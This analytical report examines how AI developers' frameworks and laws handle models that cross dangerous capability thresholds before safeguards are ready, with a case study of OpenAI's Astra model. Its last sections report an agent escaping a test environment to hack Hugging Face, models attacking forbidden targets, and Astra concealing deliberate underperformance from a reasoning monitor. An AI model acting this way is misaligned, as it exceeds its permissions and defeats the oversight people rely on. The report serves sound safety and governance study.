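OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* reports that the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment for the release of o1, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. But the framework doesn't require the committee to review a model before release, so a decision stands unless someone intervenes.

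### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 a dispute arose over the staff who assess OpenAI's models. The company's first framework, from December 2023, set up a Preparedness team alongside the Safety Advisory Group, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

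*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account on 17 August. According to that account, OpenAI had given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and explained that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to the article on 18 August, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that no one disputed that the work had been divided by subject.

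The two accounts therefore differ mainly on whether specialists in separate groups under one manager still form a team. Constantin worried that no single team now had a full view of the dangers. Jain's role partly addresses this, but some dangers involve more than one specialty. For example, a specialist who looks only at cyberattacks on outsiders could miss the danger that a model hacks OpenAI's own monitoring.

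The reorganisation did not change who approves a release. Under the April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework does not require a separate Preparedness team, so OpenAI could have disbanded the team without violating the framework, even though the Safety Advisory Group's advice depends on the quality of the reports it receives.

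### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision on a safety case to an internal governance body, and other company documents give a better idea of who is involved. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, the company's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, can approve response plans. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Google DeepMind (2025) says the council analyses risks and recommends safety measures. It works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group.

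A different body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). The April proposal would therefore probably need this forum's approval, with a safety case if the model had reached a critical capability level. The AGI Safety Council might already have approved the response plan after the February alert.

The AGI Futures Council, which Google describes as complementing the launch forums, consists of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It may include the only people in these descriptions from outside management. An Alphabet director can presumably raise concerns there, but there is no sign that anyone outside management votes on a particular release or response plan.

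One advantage of spreading decisions across several bodies is that a researcher who wants to release a model must persuade people who did not build it. But it also makes responsibility harder to trace than at Anthropic and OpenAI, where an outsider knows which office to blame for a bad decision.

### Consent and intervention

The table compares the rules for approving a release or an interim measure.

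| Rule | Do those who sign answer for commercial results? | Who can block the decision? | Must approval come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2: interim measures | The chief executive does; the policy does not exclude the officer from commercial duties | Probably either of the two, by refusing to sign | Yes, from the two executives |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: ordinary Risk Report | As above | Probably either of the two | The executives must approve the report, but a release can come between reports |
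| Anthropic, version 3.4: marginal risk plays a major role | Trustees and directors must also approve | The board or the trust, as well as the executives | Probably, but the policy does not tie approval to the release date |
| OpenAI | The chief executive does; on safety, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision | Yes, from the leadership; not from the committee or the board |
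| Google DeepMind, version 3.1: safety case | Probably, since the approving bodies are internal | The internal governance body | Yes, before external release |

A body that must consent has more influence than one that may intervene. If Anthropic's trust doubts a marginal-risk argument and does nothing, the company lacks the approval it needs, whereas OpenAI's release goes ahead unless its committee intervenes. Directors who are busy, poorly informed or reluctant to confront a chief executive are more likely to do nothing than to overrule a decision.

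The main arguments for letting executives decide are speed and knowledge. OpenAI announced new controls on Astra within a day of its August finding, and a board that had to meet first might have taken longer. Executives also work with the people who run the tests, while a trustee may see only a summary. Anthropic's decision to stop asking its board to approve tests in advance supports this argument.

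The argument that outsiders know too little is the weaker of the two, because a company can inform them better. OpenAI agreed that Kolter could attend all meetings of the corporation's board and receive everything its directors receive, including any extra safety information. Even a well-briefed trustee will know less than the engineers, but this is also true of a chief executive.

The main argument against letting executives decide is that a chief executive answers for the revenue lost to a delay, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Suppose waiting until 20 June would cost the developer $200 million in lost sales, and releasing early carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, five times the cost of waiting. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected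 loss is at most $50 million. An executive who considered only the company's interests would release the model early.

An approval rule is most useful when executives care only about their company's value, though many care about more than that. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the Safety Advisory Group can correct an honest mistake, but they are less likely to resist commercial pressure from a chief executive who may control their appointments. OpenAI's leadership controls appointments to the Safety Advisory Group.

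Speed matters most when a company needs to restrict a model. Waiting ten days for a board meeting would mean ten more days of exposure if the March model were already on sale, but usually only ten days of lost sales if it were unreleased. So it would make sense to let the chief executive restrict a model alone but require outside consent to go ahead without the full safeguards. None of the three companies has adopted this as a general rule. Such a rule would need an exception for cases in which delay is itself dangerous, such as when defenders need a new model to find and fix software flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

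## Whether boards, trustees, governments and the public must be told

None of the three current frameworks has a general rule that the developer must tell anyone outside management when a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, version 2.2, required the company to tell its board, its trust and the US government about a model that needed stronger protection. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release and Anthropic's trust can request an outside review, but only if they know there is a problem. Much of this information eventually appears in a launch document or a periodic report, but by then the safeguards may be ready.

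### Boards and trustees

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could decide to deploy a model once it had passed the capability or safeguards assessment. They had to share that decision, the underlying report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". If they approved interim measures instead, they had to share their plan with both bodies, but the policy set no deadline. In the running example, they could have approved the pathogen filter on 16 March, released the model on 1 April and sent the board their plan on 15 April.

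It makes sense not to require notice first for a model already on sale, because the filter should go on at once and the directors can be told afterwards. The case for prior notice is stronger for a new model, because nobody is using it yet and a release without the full safeguards is the kind the directors have most reason to question. The ordinary rule for decisions to deploy covered models that had passed one of Anthropic's two assessments. A model on interim measures had passed neither, so the rule does not seem to have applied, although someone could argue that releasing the model was still a decision to deploy.

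The clause on withdrawing a model or deleting its weights did not mention the board or the trust. Both would surely have heard if the company deleted its best model, but perhaps not in time to discuss it.

Since version 3.0, the two executives have had to share each Risk Report with the board "promptly" after approving it, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. The board therefore receives notice with each report, every three to six months, whereas version 2.2 tied notice to each deployment decision. If Anthropic releases a model between reports, the policy does not require the executives to tell the board separately. If the model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must publish an analysis, which the directors could read like anyone else.

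The trust is better placed than the board to learn of a safeguard gap. The briefings that Anthropic added in April 2026 must cover model training, capability tests, mitigations and risk analyses, so the trust should learn from them both that a model has a dangerous ability and that its protections are unfinished. But Anthropic promises only to hold them "regularly". The trust would hear about the March model by mid-April if briefings were monthly, but might not hear until September if there were two a year. The clause does not mention the board, which gets quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy. A safeguard gap may not be a breach under version 3.4, so those updates need not include it.

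OpenAI's framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports. It does not require OpenAI to tell the committee when a model reaches High or Critical capability, or when the leadership accepts a risk that the Safety Advisory Group advised against. The committee could demand a report on every such case. Unless it does, its power to halt a release depends on managers volunteering the information. OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does require OpenAI to present material changes to that document to the committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

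Google DeepMind's framework does not require anyone to tell Alphabet's directors when a model crosses a threshold before safeguards are ready. It refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but does not name a board when describing them. At least once a year, the company assesses whether it has followed the framework, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result, so they might learn of a gap up to a year late. Alphabet's directors could hear sooner through the AGI Futures Council, because some of them sit on it.

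Employees may know more than directors. Anthropic must give unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had to give them to all staff with regular clearance, but it limited circulation because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. These rules help if someone asks the right question or recognises a problem and reports it, but they do not replace a duty to inform the people who can stop a release.

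### Governments

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more protection than ASL-2, its standard level. Because of the ruling-out standard, this promise applied from 15 January in the earlier example, eight weeks before tests confirmed the danger.

The promise set no deadline, named no agency and did not specify what the notice had to contain, so Anthropic did not have to say whether the stronger protections were in place. An official who learned that a model required ASL-3 safeguards might reasonably assume that it had them. A footnote partly made up for this. If Anthropic kept a model from the public but continued training it or gave it to a few users, it expected that it would "likely" share details of the tests with the government instead of publishing them.

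Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, and version 3.4 does not restore it. Two provisions still involve officials. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to an attack, recommend policies for detecting and responding to them early, and share this work with policymakers. If Anthropic relies partly on the marginal-risk argument when the risk across the industry is high, its Risk Report must describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. These provisions could lead to better policy, but they don't require Anthropic to tell officials that a particular model currently lacks its safeguards.

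OpenAI's framework does not require it to notify any government when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI may consider the US government's views when deciding which dangers to track. The framework also lists consulting US officials as a possible response if a model could help with nuclear or radiological weapons, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. But nuclear risk is only a research category in the framework, with no High or Critical threshold. For biological weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement, OpenAI decides whether to contact the authorities. The rewrite that Axios reported in August 2026 could change this.

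Only Google DeepMind currently has a clause that addresses something like a safeguard gap. If it assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company aims to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities. It stated this aim in nearly the same words in February 2025, so the April 2026 update did not make it firmer.

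Several conditions must hold before this clause applies:

- The model must have reached the critical level. Passing the alert threshold below it is not enough.
- The risk must be unmitigated. A developer with a weak pathogen filter could argue that it has partly mitigated the risk.
- The risk must be material and must concern public safety as a whole. A developer might decide that an unreleased model on a reasonably secure server does not qualify.
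- Sharing the information must help to make frontier AI safer, in the company's own judgment.

Even then, Google DeepMind only aims to share information, and it sets no deadline. It may include information about the model, subject to confidentiality and the protection of proprietary material. Under this text, the developer in the running example could tell the authorities on 13 March, or it could decide that its security was adequate and tell them nothing.

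Early notice to a government is useful because officials can do things the developer can't, such as warn companies that sell synthetic DNA, help test the model, or share intelligence about groups that might try to steal it. A developer might worry that officials will leak the information or use it to demand access to the model. That is a reason to choose the agency and channel carefully, which the developer can do before any model crosses a threshold.

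### What the public learns under Anthropic's policy

Under version 2.2, Anthropic published summaries of its Capability and Safeguards Reports when it deployed a model. If it held a model back until the safeguards were ready, the public would have learned about the gap only after it had closed, if at all. If it released a model with interim measures, the public should at least have seen a summary of what the model could do. That summary might not have covered the interim measures, because a Safeguards Report was supposed to argue that the company had met the full standard.

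Outsiders might have learned that Anthropic's security was behind schedule before a model needed it, because Anthropic promised to share an update on its progress around a set checkpoint. It would reach that checkpoint when a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By then it aimed to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard or be close to it. Anthropic also promised periodic information about reported breaches and "other implementation challenges", which could have included a gap in security, but probably in general terms.

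The current policy requires Anthropic to publish much more, mainly through the Risk Reports. But the timing of these reports matters for a fourteen-week gap, and version 3.4 loosened the timing rules. Before July 2026, a report had to cover every model that was public when it was published. Now Anthropic can set a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The report may include later information, but Anthropic does not promise that this information is complete.

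Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the developer released its model in January. On 12 March it finds that the model is over the threshold, and on 31 March it publishes a Risk Report with a coverage date of 1 March. Under version 3.0, it would have to discuss the finding in that report, with 81 days of the gap remaining. Under version 3.4, it could leave the finding for the next report, due by the end of September, and the public might not learn of the gap until 102 days after it closed.

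Anthropic says the change lets it write more thorough reports without adding recent developments at the last minute. This is a fair reason for a fixed coverage date, since a report that staff keep rewriting may never be finished. But a separate rule could have required a brief notice whenever a public model crosses a threshold after that date. The rule for updates between reports doesn't require this, because it applies to public models only when Anthropic deploys a new one.

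The 30-day rule, which Anthropic has also narrowed, covers unreleased models. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The risks could fall under any of the four thresholds, including the two for weapons. If the developer's engineers were using the March model, the version 3.0 rule would have required a public discussion by 11 April, ten weeks before the safeguards were ready.

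By version 3.4, the rule covered only risks from misalignment and automated research, so the company could wait until it released the March model to report the model's ability to provide information about pathogens. Neither version applies to a model that the company only stores.

Anthropic may also leave things out of the public report, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety. Since July 2026, it must disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason. An outside reviewer, when there is one, sees everything Anthropic can legally share and comments publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. This is an improvement on version 2.2, which promised only to publish key information without "sensitive details".

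### What the public learns from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI makes a "major" deployment, it publishes test results and the reasons for its decision. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarise this material to protect safety or intellectual property. Because OpenAI's rule is to delay deploying a High model until its safeguards are sufficient, most of these documents will appear after the safeguards are ready. Readers may not learn how long OpenAI had the model before then.

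If the developer gave its model to 200 vetted laboratories in April, before a general release in June, it could decide that the limited release was not a major deployment and publish nothing until June. People outside the laboratories might not know about the model until then.

OpenAI's list of security practices for High models includes sharing security findings, repairs and audit results with internal stakeholders "periodically" and summarising them for the public. A public summary might show that important controls were unfinished, but the framework sets no schedule and does not require that much detail. OpenAI must also acknowledge publicly if it lowers its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

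OpenAI has told the public more than its framework requires. It announced its August finding on Astra within a day, saying it wanted to be "transparent with the public and the safety and security communities". Its 18 August update also came while it was still strengthening the safeguards, so readers learned of the gap while it still existed. The framework would have let OpenAI wait until release.

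Google DeepMind aims to share information about unmitigated risks with government authorities but has no similar aim for the public. Google publishes safety documents about its models, such as the report on Gemini 4 Argon. But a model at a critical level can't go on general release until an internal body has accepted the remaining risk, so a document published at launch normally describes a gap in safeguards the company believes it has closed.

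### Should a developer announce that its safeguards are missing?

Public notice during a gap could help attackers, which is a serious argument against it. If the developer announces on 13 March that its model can help make a pathogen, and that its new weight security will be ready on 20 June, thieves learn what to steal and how long they have. Publishing the weaknesses of the pathogen filter would be worse, since attackers could start using them the same day.

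This is a good reason to withhold details, but a weaker reason to keep the whole gap secret. The developer could disclose that a model has crossed a threshold and that access to it is restricted, without describing the missing controls. OpenAI did roughly this in its August announcement. If a model is already on sale, attackers may have found the weakness, while hospitals, laboratories and security teams may not know to prepare.

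The argument against publishing the details hardly applies to confidential notice. A trustee or government official can receive them without publishing them, and adding recipients makes a leak only slightly more likely. It would be reasonable to tell the board, the trust and one government agency within days. The public could get a short statement immediately and a full account when the safeguards work. None of the three frameworks sets out this sequence.

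Notices can also become routine. Once most new models need ASL-3 protection, an agency learns little from hearing about each one. It would learn more from a notice sent only when a model has crossed a threshold and lacks the required safeguards, because such notices should be rare and would give the agency something to act on.

### What the law requires

Laws now set some minimum duties, but most of their rules on urgent reporting apply to incidents, and a model can be dangerous and poorly protected for weeks without causing one.

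According to METR's guide to AI regulations, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) makes the commitments in a large developer's published framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the binding texts are their separate compliance documents.

The legal documents can still matter during a gap. In its compliance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient protection. The compliance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower bar than in the Preparedness Framework. California might therefore have grounds to fine OpenAI if it released a model with an inadequate filter. But a single fine of $1 million is far less than the $200 million in sales that the developer in the earlier example would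 lose by waiting.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The act's definition covers theft of model weights and loss of control of a model only if they lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that has crossed a threshold without its safeguards in place does not, by itself, meet the definition.

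Another provision of the act is the closest California comes to requiring notice before anything goes wrong. Large developers must send the same office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Three months last at most 92 days, so on that schedule at least one summary would fall due during the developer's 100-day gap. The summary might not mention the problem if the developer considered only what its own engineers could do with the model and left out theft.

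New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it runs from an incident, so crossing a capability threshold does not trigger it.

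Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company had used a model for fourteen weeks without the protections it had promised, but with only one audit a year, this would usually happen after the gap had closed.

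The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further for models on the European market. A company that follows the code gives the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, including why it considers the risks acceptable. OpenAI promises to update this report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Discovering in March that a model released in January can help make a pathogen would surely qualify, so the AI Office could learn of the gap even if no incident had occurred.

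The update may take time because OpenAI will first complete a new risk assessment, for which its compliance framework sets no deadline. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It may skip an update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The duty to update is less useful for an unreleased model, because the first report comes when the model goes on the market.

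The code's other reporting duties concern serious incidents. A safety framework that METR (2025) hosts, written in the code's terms, bases reporting times on the severity of the incident. The framework also provides for publishing summaries of model reports "as necessary", so European officials may learn more than the public.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary White House accord made in September 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These steps could allow more people to notice when a model's safeguards aren't ready, and the standards might yet require companies to report it. The steps Reuters describes do not include telling the government when a model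 crosses a threshold.

Legislators have a practical reason to focus on incidents, since a death or a stolen file is easier to establish than a dangerous ability, which the developer has to judge. If a company had to notify the government whenever it concluded that a model was over a threshold, it would have another reason to avoid that conclusion. A law could reduce this problem by requiring notice when a company cannot rule the ability out, as Anthropic's old promise effectively did. Some of these notices would be false alarms, but that is far less serious for an agency than learning about a dangerous model after someone has used it.

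| Rule | Who hears | What triggers notice | Would they learn of the gap while it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Board and trust | Approval of interim measures; no deadline | Probably, but perhaps after release |
| | US government | A model needs more than ASL-2 protection; no deadline | Probably of the need for safeguards; not necessarily that they were missing |
| | Public | Deployment of a model | Perhaps, if Anthropic released it with interim measures |
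| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Board and trust | Approval of a Risk Report; regular briefings for the trust | The trust probably, if briefings are frequent; the board perhaps not |
| | Government | No duty to notify | Only through public reports or a voluntary notice |
| | Public | A Risk Report every three to six months; release of a significantly more capable model; a finding of much greater misalignment or automation risk in an internal model (30 days) | Sometimes; not for an unreleased model that is dangerous only because it can help make weapons |
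| OpenAI, version 2 | Board committee | No automatic trigger; the committee can demand reports | Only if it asks or managers volunteer the information |
| | Government | No duty to notify | Only if OpenAI chooses to tell it |
| | Public | A major deployment | Usually afterwards, though OpenAI announced its finding on Astra early |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Government authorities | An unmitigated and material risk to public safety; an aim, with no deadline | Possibly |
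| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident; periodic summaries of risk from internal use | Possibly, through the summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | State authorities | A critical safety incident (72 hours) | Not unless an incident occurs |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent auditors | An annual audit from 2028 | Usually afterwards |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | Release of a model; loss of the basis for accepting its risks; a serious incident | Possibly, for a released model |
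| White House accord | Outside auditors | Their appointment, due by 31 December 2026 | Uncertain; the announced steps include no duty to report a crossed threshold |

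## How OpenAI acted when its models crossed thresholds in 2026

OpenAI's models crossed both of its cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical, in 2026. In February the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High, and in September it rated Astra its first Critical model. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release for about four weeks. Its framework had never specified the safeguards for a Critical model, so the company had to write the standard while building the protections.

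### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published on 5 February, also treated the model as High in biology but not in AI self-improvement. The dispute was about cybersecurity, where a High model needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The group argued that the release also broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed the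 model lacked this ability. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify that wording.

The framework's wording supports the watchdog's reading. OpenAI's table of thresholds has one column for the harm a model might cause and another for the safeguards it needs. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the harm column, and the safeguards entry has no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any area. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that passage. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that after reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

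OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape its controls. But applying that reading requires knowing whether a model can work alone, and OpenAI told Nolan it has no definitive test of this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Under a ruling-out standard like Anthropic's old one, this uncertainty would have favoured adding the safeguards.

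California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the dispute did not immediately lead to an official interpretation of the rule. A similar case today might also depend on a different text, because OpenAI published its legal compliance document in May. Whoever was right about the wording, OpenAI clarified the rule in the document that announced the model's release. If it had amended the framework first, outsiders could have objected before the release.

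### The Hugging Face breach and the first pauses

OpenAI's first pauses of the summer followed the Hugging Face breach and did not depend on the later finding about Astra. During a test of hacking ability, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment through a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (4 August 2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that the environment was isolated.

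OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company later concluded from retrospective testing that those safeguards would have prevented the breach. This is some reassurance about released products, but developers often have to test models without safeguards to learn what the models can do, so the test environment has to be secure.

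The breach did not trigger California's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The law's definition of a critical safety incident therefore did not cover this break-in by an AI agent.

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, including Astra. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

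News reports and OpenAI's posts give different impressions of why this two-week pause happened. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links it to the framework's promise to pause when a model becomes Critical. Fortune also quotes the company as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI wrote in its 1 September post that it had paused the training after the breach to make its training infrastructure more secure.

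The later explanation probably accounts for the pause better, because it is more specific and fits what staff were saying at the time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that an OpenAI engineer described "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" at a security conference in the first week of August, before the finding on Astra. The statement in Fortune concerned the wider set of new safeguards, which responded to both events. OpenAI's posts do not give the start and end dates of the two-week pause, so it may have overlapped with the finding on Astra.

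### From the Astra finding to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model unless the work already met stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and better protection of the weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

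Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. Monitors alert staff to any likely breach of an important security boundary, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

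OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The run was for future versions of Astra, so Astra's public release did not depend on it. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

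| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The breach |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical; paused Astra work that did not meet new controls | The tests of Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause; kept its largest run on hold; announced plans to change the framework | Both |
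| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and its safeguards as sufficient for release | Further tests of the model and its safeguards |
| 3 September | Released Astra as GPT-6 Astra | The finding that the safeguards were sufficient |

In Astra's general release, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with plans to let in more vetted defenders later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack under the ordinary settings, compared with 92% under the settings for vetted defenders.

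These limits resemble the interim measures in Anthropic's old policy, although OpenAI's framework has no separate category for such measures. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that they might block legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

### How the response compares with the framework

OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI halted only some of Astra's development. It continued some training and evaluations that met its new security requirements. It also moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which was sensible because it needed that work to finish the safeguards.

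Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only once OpenAI had found that Astra was Critical, the company may not have had to halt anything in August. On this reading there was no safeguard gap on the public record, because OpenAI announced that finding on 1 September together with its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient. If the rule applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the gap would have started in August. OpenAI acted more cautiously than the first reading requires, but another company could use that reading to keep training until its safeguards were ready and then announce the finding.

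The separate requirement for sufficient safeguards during development probably also applied in August, because OpenAI thought Astra might already be Critical. That requirement would also cover the training run for future versions. OpenAI described its training controls in some detail, but its explicit findings of sufficient safeguards were about Astra's release. Outsiders therefore have less evidence about the decision to restart the large run than about the decision to release the model.

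OpenAI had not specified Critical safeguards beforehand. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements in the weeks since the Hugging Face breach. Its post of 1 September comes closest to a published Critical standard for cybersecurity. In it, OpenAI wrote that safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on well-defended targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so nobody outside the company could comment on the standard before OpenAI applied it.

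OpenAI followed the framework's usual procedure in deciding to release. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. It is less clear who ordered the August pauses, because OpenAI's posts describe them only as the company's decisions.

OpenAI also told the government more than the framework required. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. The company promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing Astra. The public did not learn of the two-week training pause until 18 August.

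### The evidence for releasing Astra

The best-known figure in OpenAI's case for release comes from a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers and other protections that customers' requests normally pass through, so the figure measures only one layer of defence.

The comparison also overstates the older model's weakness in ordinary use. OpenAI told other AI models to write attack prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data. This makes the result more convincing, though a human attacker with a new method might still do better.

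An 8.5% failure rate would be too high for a Critical model with no other protection. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten such prompts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Cybersecurity, the only area in which OpenAI rated Astra Critical, had the weakest results of the five categories tested.

The case for release therefore depends heavily on the complete system, which OpenAI also tested. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports no longer produced working attacks on OpenAI's benchmark. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and added protections against them. Four outside companies that specialise in such testing found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, even though OpenAI showed them which layer had blocked each attempt. This is better evidence of protection against misuse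 than the 91.5% figure.

OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone on its own. For one test, built after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set very difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its safety report to clarify that zero attacks in one test doesn't show that a model will respect every limit.

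| Test | Conditions | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing cyber jailbreaks | No production safeguards; prompts designed to defeat earlier models | Refused 91.5% | Refused 59% |
| Leaving a forbidden target alone | No production safeguards; very difficult hacking tasks | Attacked in 0% of attempts | Attacked in 55.4% |
| Respecting warnings at work | No production safeguards; mostly low-stakes simulated tasks | Tried to get around 19% | Tried to get around 64% |
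| Avoiding serious unauthorised actions | Simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks at OpenAI | 34 flags | 73 flags |
| Revealing deliberate underperformance | Models told to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it from a monitor reading their reasoning | Monitor caught less than 11% | Monitor caught nearly 100% |

Outside tests of Astra's behaviour were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, for instance by trying to add malicious code to other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it might behave better in a real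 situation, but the institute could not yet tell.

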